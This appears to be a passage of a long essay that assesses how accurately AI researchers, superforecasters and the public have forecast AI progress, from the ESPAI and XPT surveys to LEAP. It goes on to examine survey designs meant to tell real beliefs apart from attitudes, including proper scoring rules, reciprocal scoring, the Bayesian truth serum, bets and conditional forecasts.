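Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, using the median answers of the respondents who gave years. He counted what labs had publicly achieved and allowed them a year to achieve it, so he checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey. By his estimate, the researchers expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones in that time. He judged that it had reached 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

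The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5. When Levermore randomly swapped the dates among the milestones, the score was 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

Levermore's table of results supports only a weaker conclusion. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28 per cent chance and scored 0.22. The random swap also scored worse than the average over all possible swaps, which is about 0.27 by the same method. Roughly one swap in nine would do at least as well as the real forecasts. However, Levermore's method slightly understates the researchers' accuracy, because he rounded most of their probabilities down.

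The order of the milestones can be checked more directly.

| Median wait for a 50% chance | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 6 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0 |

AI reached half of the milestones that researchers expected soonest and none of the four they thought most distant. The researchers were poor at ordering the milestones in between. Among pairs of one reached and one unreached milestone with different forecast dates, they had put the reached one first 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with so few milestones the difference could be luck. Nearly half of the median forecasts were exactly ten years, so the researchers may have been using a round number for anything that seemed neither close nor remote.

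The surveyed researchers erred in both directions. According to Levermore, AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics. The published 2016 results gave even odds that a machine could beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds by 2019 and fold laundry as well as a shop worker by 2022. He judged that neither had happened by early 2023. General enthusiasm or scepticism about AI would have shifted all the dates in the same direction. Pride in writing and programming might explain why researchers expected machines to master those skills too late, but it would not explain their mistakes about computer games.

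Levermore scored answers in only one of the two formats. When he compared the formats for ten milestones, respondents who gave probabilities expected later dates for five, earlier dates for two and the same dates for three. The other half of the sample might therefore have scored differently, despite being just as well informed.

### Mathematics

The largest errors concern mathematics. In 2016, researchers thought that routinely coming up with and proving theorems fit for top journals would take AI longer than any of the other 31 milestones. They gave it even odds of happening by 2059.

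In 2023 the organisers added a harder-sounding milestone: solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents expected it to take 27 years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the 2024 round, and Todd reports that the median date for this milestone was about 2054.

Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

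The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run the proof through several separately written checkers.

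According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. With that much human guidance, the proof doesn't clearly meet ESPAI's condition. The Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI attributes to its model, is the better candidate.

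An event with even odds of happening within 30 years, and the same chance each year, has about a 4 per cent chance of happening within 21 months, the time between the 2024 survey and the Navier–Stokes announcement. One surprise of that size would not prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. But the milestone about publishable theorems also seems to have arrived, or nearly arrived, more than thirty years early. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Anthropic reports that a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in the process raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Nobody had set it that problem. Whether AI does such work "routinely and autonomously" is still open to argument.

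In 2025, LEAP asked a more lenient question, about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was 60 per cent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, even though Alpöge guided the work. One event can't show whether 60 per cent was right, because forecasts of 30 and 90 per cent would both have allowed for it. The timing is more informative, because a 60 per cent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 6 per cent a year, and a panelist who reasoned this way would have been surprised to see it happen so soon. Todd, a panelist, had given it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

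Given these errors, researchers reacting to ChatGPT may well have considered what chatbots showed about each task and still drawn the wrong conclusion about mathematics. Their almost unchanged date for publishable theorems suggests that they did consider each task. Todd made a similar mistake when he assumed that finding difficult but known answers was much easier for AI than having new insights. Someone can be wrong about how those two abilities are related without having any particular feeling about AI.

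### Four surprises in the XPT

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with them. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
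| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four tests in the table. These errors are weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent errors would be, because improvements in the same language models led to all four results. Someone who underestimated those models in 2022 would have been wrong on every test.

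Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, so they evidently had some relevant knowledge. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

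Experts were thus more hopeful than superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. We would expect this if people who work on a technology tend to be enthusiastic about it. The sample is small, and the experts on the two subjects were different people, but the pattern is a reason not to take the AI experts' greater accuracy as proof of better judgment.

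An earlier contest suggests that some experts learn from such misses. Sarma and colleagues describe how the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, and the true score on MATH was far into the upper tail of their predictions. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

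### Task lengths and the last eighteen months

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks AI can complete. An 80 per cent time horizon of three hours means a system succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert three hours.

In spring 2026 LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon any system would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the growth the experts had expected by December had occurred less than three weeks after the survey opened. In October Todd wrote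 that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track.

The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters gave even odds of this happening by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters, who had expected the least from AI in the XPT, now expected the fastest progress on this measure.

Todd's comparison covers the eighteen months to October 2026 and includes some of his own forecasts, which were higher than most.

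| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

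Researchers, superforecasters and the public all expected too little progress, but he found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

This comparison is informal because the forecasters didn't all answer the same questions, and company leaders, who have a commercial reason to promise fast progress, chose what to predict. When progress is fast, anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate, whether the prediction comes from evidence, enthusiasm or marketing. A slow period would make habitual sceptics look accurate in the same way.

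Even in this period, some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid acceleration. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on its quantitative predictions. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Both had worked on the scenario, so they were grading their own forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

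### Late forecasts as beliefs

Ordinary mistakes in reasoning can make a run of forecasts too late, just as a sceptical attitude can. Todd identifies two of his own. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI would keep to the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also failed to see that test scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20. People who expect scores to rise by the same number of points each year will therefore forecast too little growth.

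He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. This is his own account, but it fits what happened to the researchers in Steinhardt's contest. People who can find a faulty step in their reasoning, fix it and then forecast better were reporting beliefs, not just expressing an attitude such as dislike of AI hype.

The errors would look more like an attitude if they were the same size regardless of what the researchers knew about each subject. The 2016 forecasts don't show that pattern, since they were too early for laundry and Angry Birds and decades too late for theorems. But the researchers ordered the milestones only a little better than chance, so the evidence that they knew which would come first is also modest.

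### From near milestones to distant dates

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there is reason to expect some foresight from AI researchers because long-term progress in many technologies, including computer hardware and solar energy, has been remarkably regular, even though individual breakthroughs are hard to predict. An expert who knows the trend can extend it. They also cited a long-term study by Tetlock in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

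Extending a trend works best when the forecaster knows which point on the trend corresponds to the milestone. Researchers can at least measure how far there is to go when a milestone is defined by a test score or task length, but they have no such scale for "every task."

The date for all tasks also depends on whichever task takes longest. Suppose machines will master mathematics in 10 years instead of the 43 that researchers expected, but will take 30 years to match a skilled electrician in an unfamiliar house. The date for all tasks is still 30 years away despite the error about mathematics, unless AI that is good at research also speeds up work on robots. It would therefore be a mistake to correct that date by the average error on near milestones, even if the average were known precisely. The correction should use the error on the hardest task, which nobody can measure yet.

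There is little evidence on whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones. Levermore found no evidence either way, and short-run accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to views on existential risk.

One part of the long-range forecast can now be checked. In 2016 the averaged curve gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. They could not, which was the likely outcome under a 10 per cent forecast, but also under a forecast of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

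More useful checks will be possible when the next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave at least even odds that 33 of 39 narrower tasks would be feasible within ten years, so by 2033 it should be possible to tell whether they ordered those tasks better than respondents did in 2016. The 2023 survey's even-odds date for all tasks is 2047, fourteen years later.

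## Survey designs meant to separate belief from feeling

Most predicted arrival dates are too far away to check, so researchers have looked for ways to tell during a survey whether people mean their answers as forecasts. The simplest is to pay respondents for accuracy. Someone who picks a number to express her feelings about a subject has a reason to stop if an inaccurate answer loses her money.

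### Paying for correct answers

The best-known experiments are about American politics. Democrats and Republicans often disagree even about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or they may know the right answer but give the one that favors their party.

Some people clearly answer survey questions to support their side rather than to report what they believe. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of two inauguration crowds and asked which contained more people. About 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the crowd at his inauguration, which was obviously smaller, compared with only 2 per cent of Clinton voters.

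In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues tested how much small payments for correct answers reduce partisan disagreement about facts. In their first experiment, the payments reduced the gap between the parties by about 55 per cent. In their second, they reduced it by about 60 per cent, or by about 80 per cent when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know".

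Paying for "don't know" matters because people who have no answer may otherwise respond out of loyalty. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 30 cents, someone who cares only about money should guess only when she thinks her chance of being right is above 30 per cent. Disagreement shrank further when "don't know" was paid, which suggests that some of it had come from people who realised they had no belief to report.

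In *You Cannot Be Serious*, also from 2015, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that paying people for correct answers roughly halved partisan differences in what they said about the economy. An on-screen request to answer accurately, without payment, also reduced these differences.

Researchers disagree about what paying respondents for correct answers changes. It may make people answer more honestly, think harder, or give whatever answer they expect the researcher to count as correct. For example, a voter who distrusts official unemployment figures might still repeat them for a dollar. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers to questions about political rumours and found that most people who endorsed the rumours seemed to believe them. When Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) paid for correct answers, most of the partisan gap in answers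 remained.

No published survey appears to have paid a random half of AI researchers for accurate forecasts and left the other half unpaid. If both halves gave the same dates, that would count against cheering, at least where the payments were large enough to matter. It would not rule out the attitude reading, because in Kahneman and colleagues' theory, a person who imagines one dying bird and offers $80 to save birds thinks she has answered the question, so paying her to be honest would not change her answer.

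Paying people for honest answers doesn't rule out constructed answers either. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that people's reported beliefs depend on an uninformative default that the question's design creates, even when the payments properly reward honesty. He reports the effect in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official data on inflation expectations.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

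An accuracy payment works only if honesty is the best way to earn it. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but reports q. Under a squared-error score, she loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Her expected loss is:

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives:

L(q) = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term. The second term is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

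Scoring by absolute error can reward a respondent for misreporting her belief. If she believes an event has probability p and reports q, she loses 1 − q when the event happens and q when it doesn't, so her expected loss is p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, this loss falls as q falls, so a respondent who believes 30 per cent does best by reporting zero.

LEAP scores probability forecasts by squared error. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, says that respondents might otherwise use a survey "to express their preferences", which is the central concern of the attitude reading. LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey and adds prizes for accuracy, whereas ESPAI pays participants the same regardless of accuracy.

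The report acknowledges that prizes can discourage honest forecasts. If only the most accurate of several hundred forecasters wins anything, a sensible forecast will rarely come first, so someone who wants the prize may do better to exaggerate and hope for an unusual outcome.

The incentive is also weak. Someone who believes 30 per cent and reports 50 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to her expected loss. If the most she can lose on the question is $100, exaggerating costs her $4 on average. If the money changes hands in 2047 and she discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, that $4 is worth about $1.40 to her now. She may also die before then, or the organisers may close down. A researcher who expects AI either to make everyone rich or to cause human extinction has little reason to care about the payment.

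### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Forecasters are told that their score will depend on how close they come to the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. The organisers can calculate this score within days, even for a question about 2100.

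If a forecaster's loss is (q − m)², where q is her answer and m is the other group's median, she should report her best guess at m. That guess will match her own belief only if she expects the others to be competent and honest and to have roughly the same evidence as she does, and if the two groups have no way to agree on an answer beforehand. Under those conditions, the truth is the natural answer for both groups to converge on.

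The method did well in tests. On questions with known outcomes, people scored reciprocally were about as accurate as people scored against the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy. The researchers then asked two separate groups of forecasters how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe these effects directly, but the two groups gave similar estimates.

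Agreement between the two groups suggests that respondents weren't careless, but both groups could share a mistake or a mood. Reciprocal scoring rewards respondents for predicting what others will say, so a researcher who privately expects human-level AI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will say 2060 does best by answering 2060. If the whole field is caught up in excitement, the scoring rewards her for giving an answer that reflects that excitement.

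People may also assume that others think as they do. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public to predict both groups' answers about AI with subjective experience. Among those who predicted years, the median researcher expected fellow researchers to say 2049 or 2050, and the researchers' own median year for even odds was 2050. The median member of the public correctly expected the public to say 2050, but expected researchers to say 2035. Both groups predicted their own members' answers well, perhaps by consulting their own views. If so, asking respondents to predict their colleagues' answers still elicits their own views, including any feelings that shape them, just as asking directly does.

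Reciprocal scoring can therefore discourage people from expressing a feeling they know is unusual, but it cannot detect a feeling the whole group shares. People can also form a guess about their colleagues on the spot as easily as a guess about AI.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. She earns points for an accurate prediction, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. For an answer k, this second part of her score is:

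log(x_k / y_k)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave the answer, and y_k is the average share that people predicted, using a geometric mean.

Suppose 30 per cent of researchers say that machines will master every task before 2050, but the average prediction was that 20 per cent would say so. Everyone who gave that answer scores log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. If the average prediction for the other answer was 80 per cent, each of the 70 per cent who gave it scores log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13.

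Prelec's argument that this rewards honesty assumes that people treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. People who expect AI before 2050 will then give higher estimates of how common that view is than people who expect it later. They should therefore expect the view to be more common than predicted on average, since the average includes the lower estimates of people who don't share it. Giving their real opinion is their best strategy, provided that others are also honest, the sample is large, and everyone starts from the same general assumptions about how opinions vary.

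Few respondents will work this out, so researchers usually tell them that honest answers score better. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec did so in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about their research practices. They told some respondents that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were under Prelec's method. In that group, 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. Because falsifying data is shameful, the higher rate is good evidence of greater honesty, though the promise of a donation may have mattered more than the scoring method.

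Prelec's method rewards honest answers whether they express beliefs or attitudes, which limits its use for testing whether timeline surveys measure attitudes. He designed it for questions without a checkable answer, including questions of taste, so it rewards an honest statement that a film is good in the same way as an honest statement that AI will arrive by 2050. Someone whose "2050" comes from enthusiasm, but who sincerely takes it for a forecast, is still answering honestly, so the method rewards her too.

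### A share of the panel or a probability

In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

The average expert's answer was 28 per cent for slow progress and 23 per cent for rapid, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate. The version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* released on 10 November 2025 presents these figures as the chance of each scenario, but the question had asked for a share of people. Yarrow compared the question to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote does not mean giving her a 55 per cent chance of winning.

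Yarrow credits another forum writer, titotal, with the full analysis. One of titotal's examples shows how far the two numbers can diverge. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and one of them puts the chance of rapid progress at 23 per cent. She expects 49 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid. If it isn't, she still expects 13 to choose it, because people will judge the same events differently. Under squared error, her best answer is the average of the two numbers, weighted by how likely each one is:

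0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 people, or 37 per cent of the panel

If her answer is scored by absolute error, the best answer is the median of what she expects. There is a 77 per cent chance that the number will be 13, so she should say 13. That is 23 per cent of the panel, which matches her 23 per cent chance of rapid progress only by coincidence.

LEAP scores estimates of this type by squared error, so a careful panelist with these views would have answered 37. The calculation can also run backwards. If a panelist expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and a share b otherwise, and her answer is s, then her probability of rapid progress is:

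p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The experts' average answer of 23 per cent could therefore stand for very different beliefs.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Only the first row, in which the panel is unanimous and always right, turns the share directly into a probability.

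Some panelists probably answered a different question from the one asked. One later wrote on the forum that it asked for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes, then retracted this as a mistake. He took his error as evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The report also presented the shares as probabilities, so some respondents very likely gave their own probability of rapid progress without considering the panel.

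Connacher Murphy of LEAP defended asking experts to predict how the panel would vote. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so LEAP could not reward accuracy on a direct question about the world, but it can score predictions against a panel vote. Murphy accepted that some people find such a meta-prediction unintuitive and that others might care less about incentives. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

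The reward was also hard to understand. The question's text said an "intersubjective metric" would be used, meaning a score based on other people's answers, but an appendix to the original report says no question in the first three surveys was resolved that way. Both statements can be true if the metric applies only to the vote in 2030. Panelists could hardly have known that, and a scoring rule encourages honest answers only from people who know what it scores.

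In a later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used three similar scenarios but asked for probabilities directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance of matching 2030 most closely and the rapid one a 14 per cent chance. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the figures for slow progress as 39 per cent among economists, 38 among AI experts, 45 among superforecasters and 41 among the public.

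Economists thus gave rapid progress a probability well below the 23 per cent share that LEAP's experts predicted, and the direction of the difference fits titotal's point. If a few panelists will choose "rapid" whatever happens, the expected share is higher than a small probability of rapid progress. But the studies surveyed different people and the later one took place closer to 2030, so the comparison is not a clean test of the wording.

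In its 2026 question about AGI, LEAP asks for the probability that a panel vote will reach a majority, rather than for the size of the vote. This avoids part of the problem, but each answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

### The slowest option on the list

Yarrow originally complained about anchoring. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow considered this close to AGI and wanted the lowest option to describe little or no progress. The list of options may have suggested that respondents should expect a great deal of progress at minimum.

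Murphy replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose "slow". Some respondents had objected that the slow scenario already existed. Later developments in software support him, since Anthropic's Mythos preview could complete three-hour tasks by May 2026.

That doesn't answer the complaint, because a list of options can influence people's answers whether or not the options are realistic. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that respondents can't have thought the slow scenario was demanding, since they gave it only 28 per cent. Yarrow replied that 95 per cent could have been explained away just as easily, as a sign that respondents had seen through the framing.

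An experiment could test whether the drift towards equal shares that Fox and Clemen found affects these answers. If it does, splitting one option into two should raise the total probability given to it. Suppose a panelist's evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of slow progress or less, but her answer gives that figure 70 per cent of the weight and an equal split among the options 30 per cent. With three options, she gives "slow" 24 per cent. If the organisers split it into "slow" and "almost none", she gives the two a total of 29 per cent. If she had a settled belief, the total would stay the same. A change would show that the options had helped to construct the answer, but not whether feelings were involved.

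*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that LEAP had tested different defaults in its forecasting tool and different orders of options, and planned to test question wording. None of the results appear to have been published by early December 2026. They could matter because panelists enter many forecasts by dragging points on a chart that also shows past data.

LEAP has also created a possible test by accident. Panelists saw a current figure of 2 per cent when they forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert forecast was 18 per cent. A later version of the source put the current figure at about 4 per cent. If a new group saw 4 per cent and still answered 18, that would suggest people had a level in mind, while an answer near 36 would suggest they had multiplied the figure they saw by nine, though someone who had thought about growth rates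 could reasonably do that too.

In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) collected experts' forecasts of the results of three economics experiments. They randomly varied the reference values, the units, the range of the slider and whether people used a slider or typed a number. The forecasts were mostly robust to these changes, which gives some grounds for optimism, but a wider slider went with higher forecasts. Predicting an experiment is easier than dating human-level AI, so LEAP's results may be less comforting.

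### Reasons and reconciled answers

LEAP also asks people to explain their forecasts. In the first three surveys, its panelists and members of the public wrote 1.7 million words. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words.

When asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, people with high forecasts often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. People with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. One mathematician wrote that current AI could not do such creative work. These are claims about the world that events can refute, and events have since refuted some of them. Someone who was only expressing dislike of AI would not need to make claims that could be proved wrong.

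Still, people can give good reasons for a number they reached in some other way. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They explained the choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. A researcher who chose a date because it was near the middle of a scale might just as sincerely explain it in terms of computing power.

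Written reasons are better at showing when respondents have understood a question differently. Respondents who gave high forecasts tended to count any real acceleration of research as "substantial" help with a Millennium problem, while those who gave low ones set a stricter standard. LEAP threw out a question about AI in schools because respondents had read it in opposite ways. If ESPAI had collected reasons, researchers might have been able to tell how many respondents thought an occupation was more than its tasks. Researchers can therefore use written reasons to rule out a misreading, which they would mistake for a feeling under some of the other designs.

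Another approach is to ask the same person a question in several formats and show her where her answers conflict. Someone might name 2043 as the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, then put the chance by 2046 at 30 per cent. The interviewer would point out that both answers can't be right and ask which one she wants to change.

Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown worked out the mathematics of reconciling inconsistent probability answers in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979). One of their approaches treats each answer as a true underlying probability plus error. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the less error-prone answers. But this assumes there is an underlying probability to recover, which is the point in dispute here.

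Researchers could learn more from how people resolve the conflict once they notice it. If most keep the year and change the percentage, regardless of which they gave first, the year is probably closer to what they believe. If they usually keep whichever answer they gave first, the question order determined the date. Nobody appears to have tried this with arrival dates.

A consistent final answer would not be enough, because of coherent arbitrariness, in which people's answers fit together but depend on an arbitrary starting point. The researchers would also have to randomise the order of the questions and check that different groups ended up with similar dates. Similar dates would be strong evidence that the wording had not produced the answers. They could still reflect attitudes, since someone may reconcile her numbers by choosing the one that suits her feelings.

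### Four months of argument

The 2022 XPT tournament gave people far more time. Hadshar reports that 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. They first forecast alone, then discussed their views in teams of experts or superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams and read another team's arguments.

The views of superforecasters and experts converged little. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster gave about a 0.4 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among experts on AI and other risks was 3 per cent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites the failure of debate to resolve such disagreements as a reason LEAP has no teams or discussion.

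A 2024 follow-up paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to examine their disagreement for eight weeks. Neither group's median estimate changed much. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

People who stand by their estimates after months of criticism did not make them up when the form appeared, so deliberation can rule out the third reading for those who take part, though not for the thousands who answer ESPAI in a few minutes. Deliberation is less able to separate attitudes from beliefs. A fixed feeling would explain why nobody changed their estimate, but so would honest differences about which evidence to trust. Two people who disagree about whether past technologies are a good guide to AI can read all the same arguments and still give very different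 estimates.

Delphi studies aim for consensus by having experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous feedback from the group. Sarma and colleagues mention a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI. If the experts' views converge, it may be because they have learned something or because they don't want to stand out. To distinguish between these explanations, the organisers could show a random half of participants only the group's numbers and the other half only its arguments.

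### Bets

A bet is limited evidence of what people believe, although economists often say that bets reveal beliefs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have had a public $20,000 bet since 2002 on whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Because the bet is at even odds, it shows at most that one man thinks the chance is above a half and the other thinks it is below. It doesn't show when either expects a machine to pass, and either might have bet for the publicity.

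Bets on distant or catastrophic events reveal even less. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

For Yudkowsky the bet works like a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If he could otherwise borrow at 2 per cent above inflation, accepting makes financial sense only if he puts the chance of catastrophe above about 35 per cent, but if his alternative is 6 per cent, it makes sense even if he thinks the chance is zero. He also said, half joking, that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's record of winning bets. A willingness to bet can therefore rule out the most casual cheering for a side, but the terms of a long bet depend on too many other things to show how likely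 a person thinks the event is.

### Saying in advance what would change the date

In a more promising design, respondents say how their forecasts would change if something specific happened. METR (2025) piloted such questions with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, under several hypothetical conditions.

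Such answers have to fit together. If E is a piece of news, such as an AI system completing eight-hour software tasks by a certain date, then the chance of human-level AI by 2050 must equal:

P(AI by 2050) = P(E) × P(AI by 2050, if E) + P(not E) × P(AI by 2050, if not E)

Someone who thinks event E has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and who would forecast 60 per cent if it happened and 20 per cent if it didn't, should forecast 40 per cent today. The organisers could ask separate groups for the conditional and unconditional forecasts, so that nobody could calculate the consistent answer and adjust their own to match.

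After asking panelists how a piece of news would change their forecasts, researchers could wait for the news and ask everyone again. If a panelist had said she would move from 40 to 60 per cent, and did, it would be hard to describe her answer as an expression of mood. Most other explanations imply a different result. If her feelings about AI determined her answer, a frightening incident that showed nothing new about its abilities might move her just as much. If she constructed an answer each time, she would probably not give the number she had predicted a year earlier, unless she remembered it.

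LEAP is well suited to this test because it surveys the same people repeatedly and already includes questions about task lengths and AGI. The news could come soon, since LEAP's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks by 2028.
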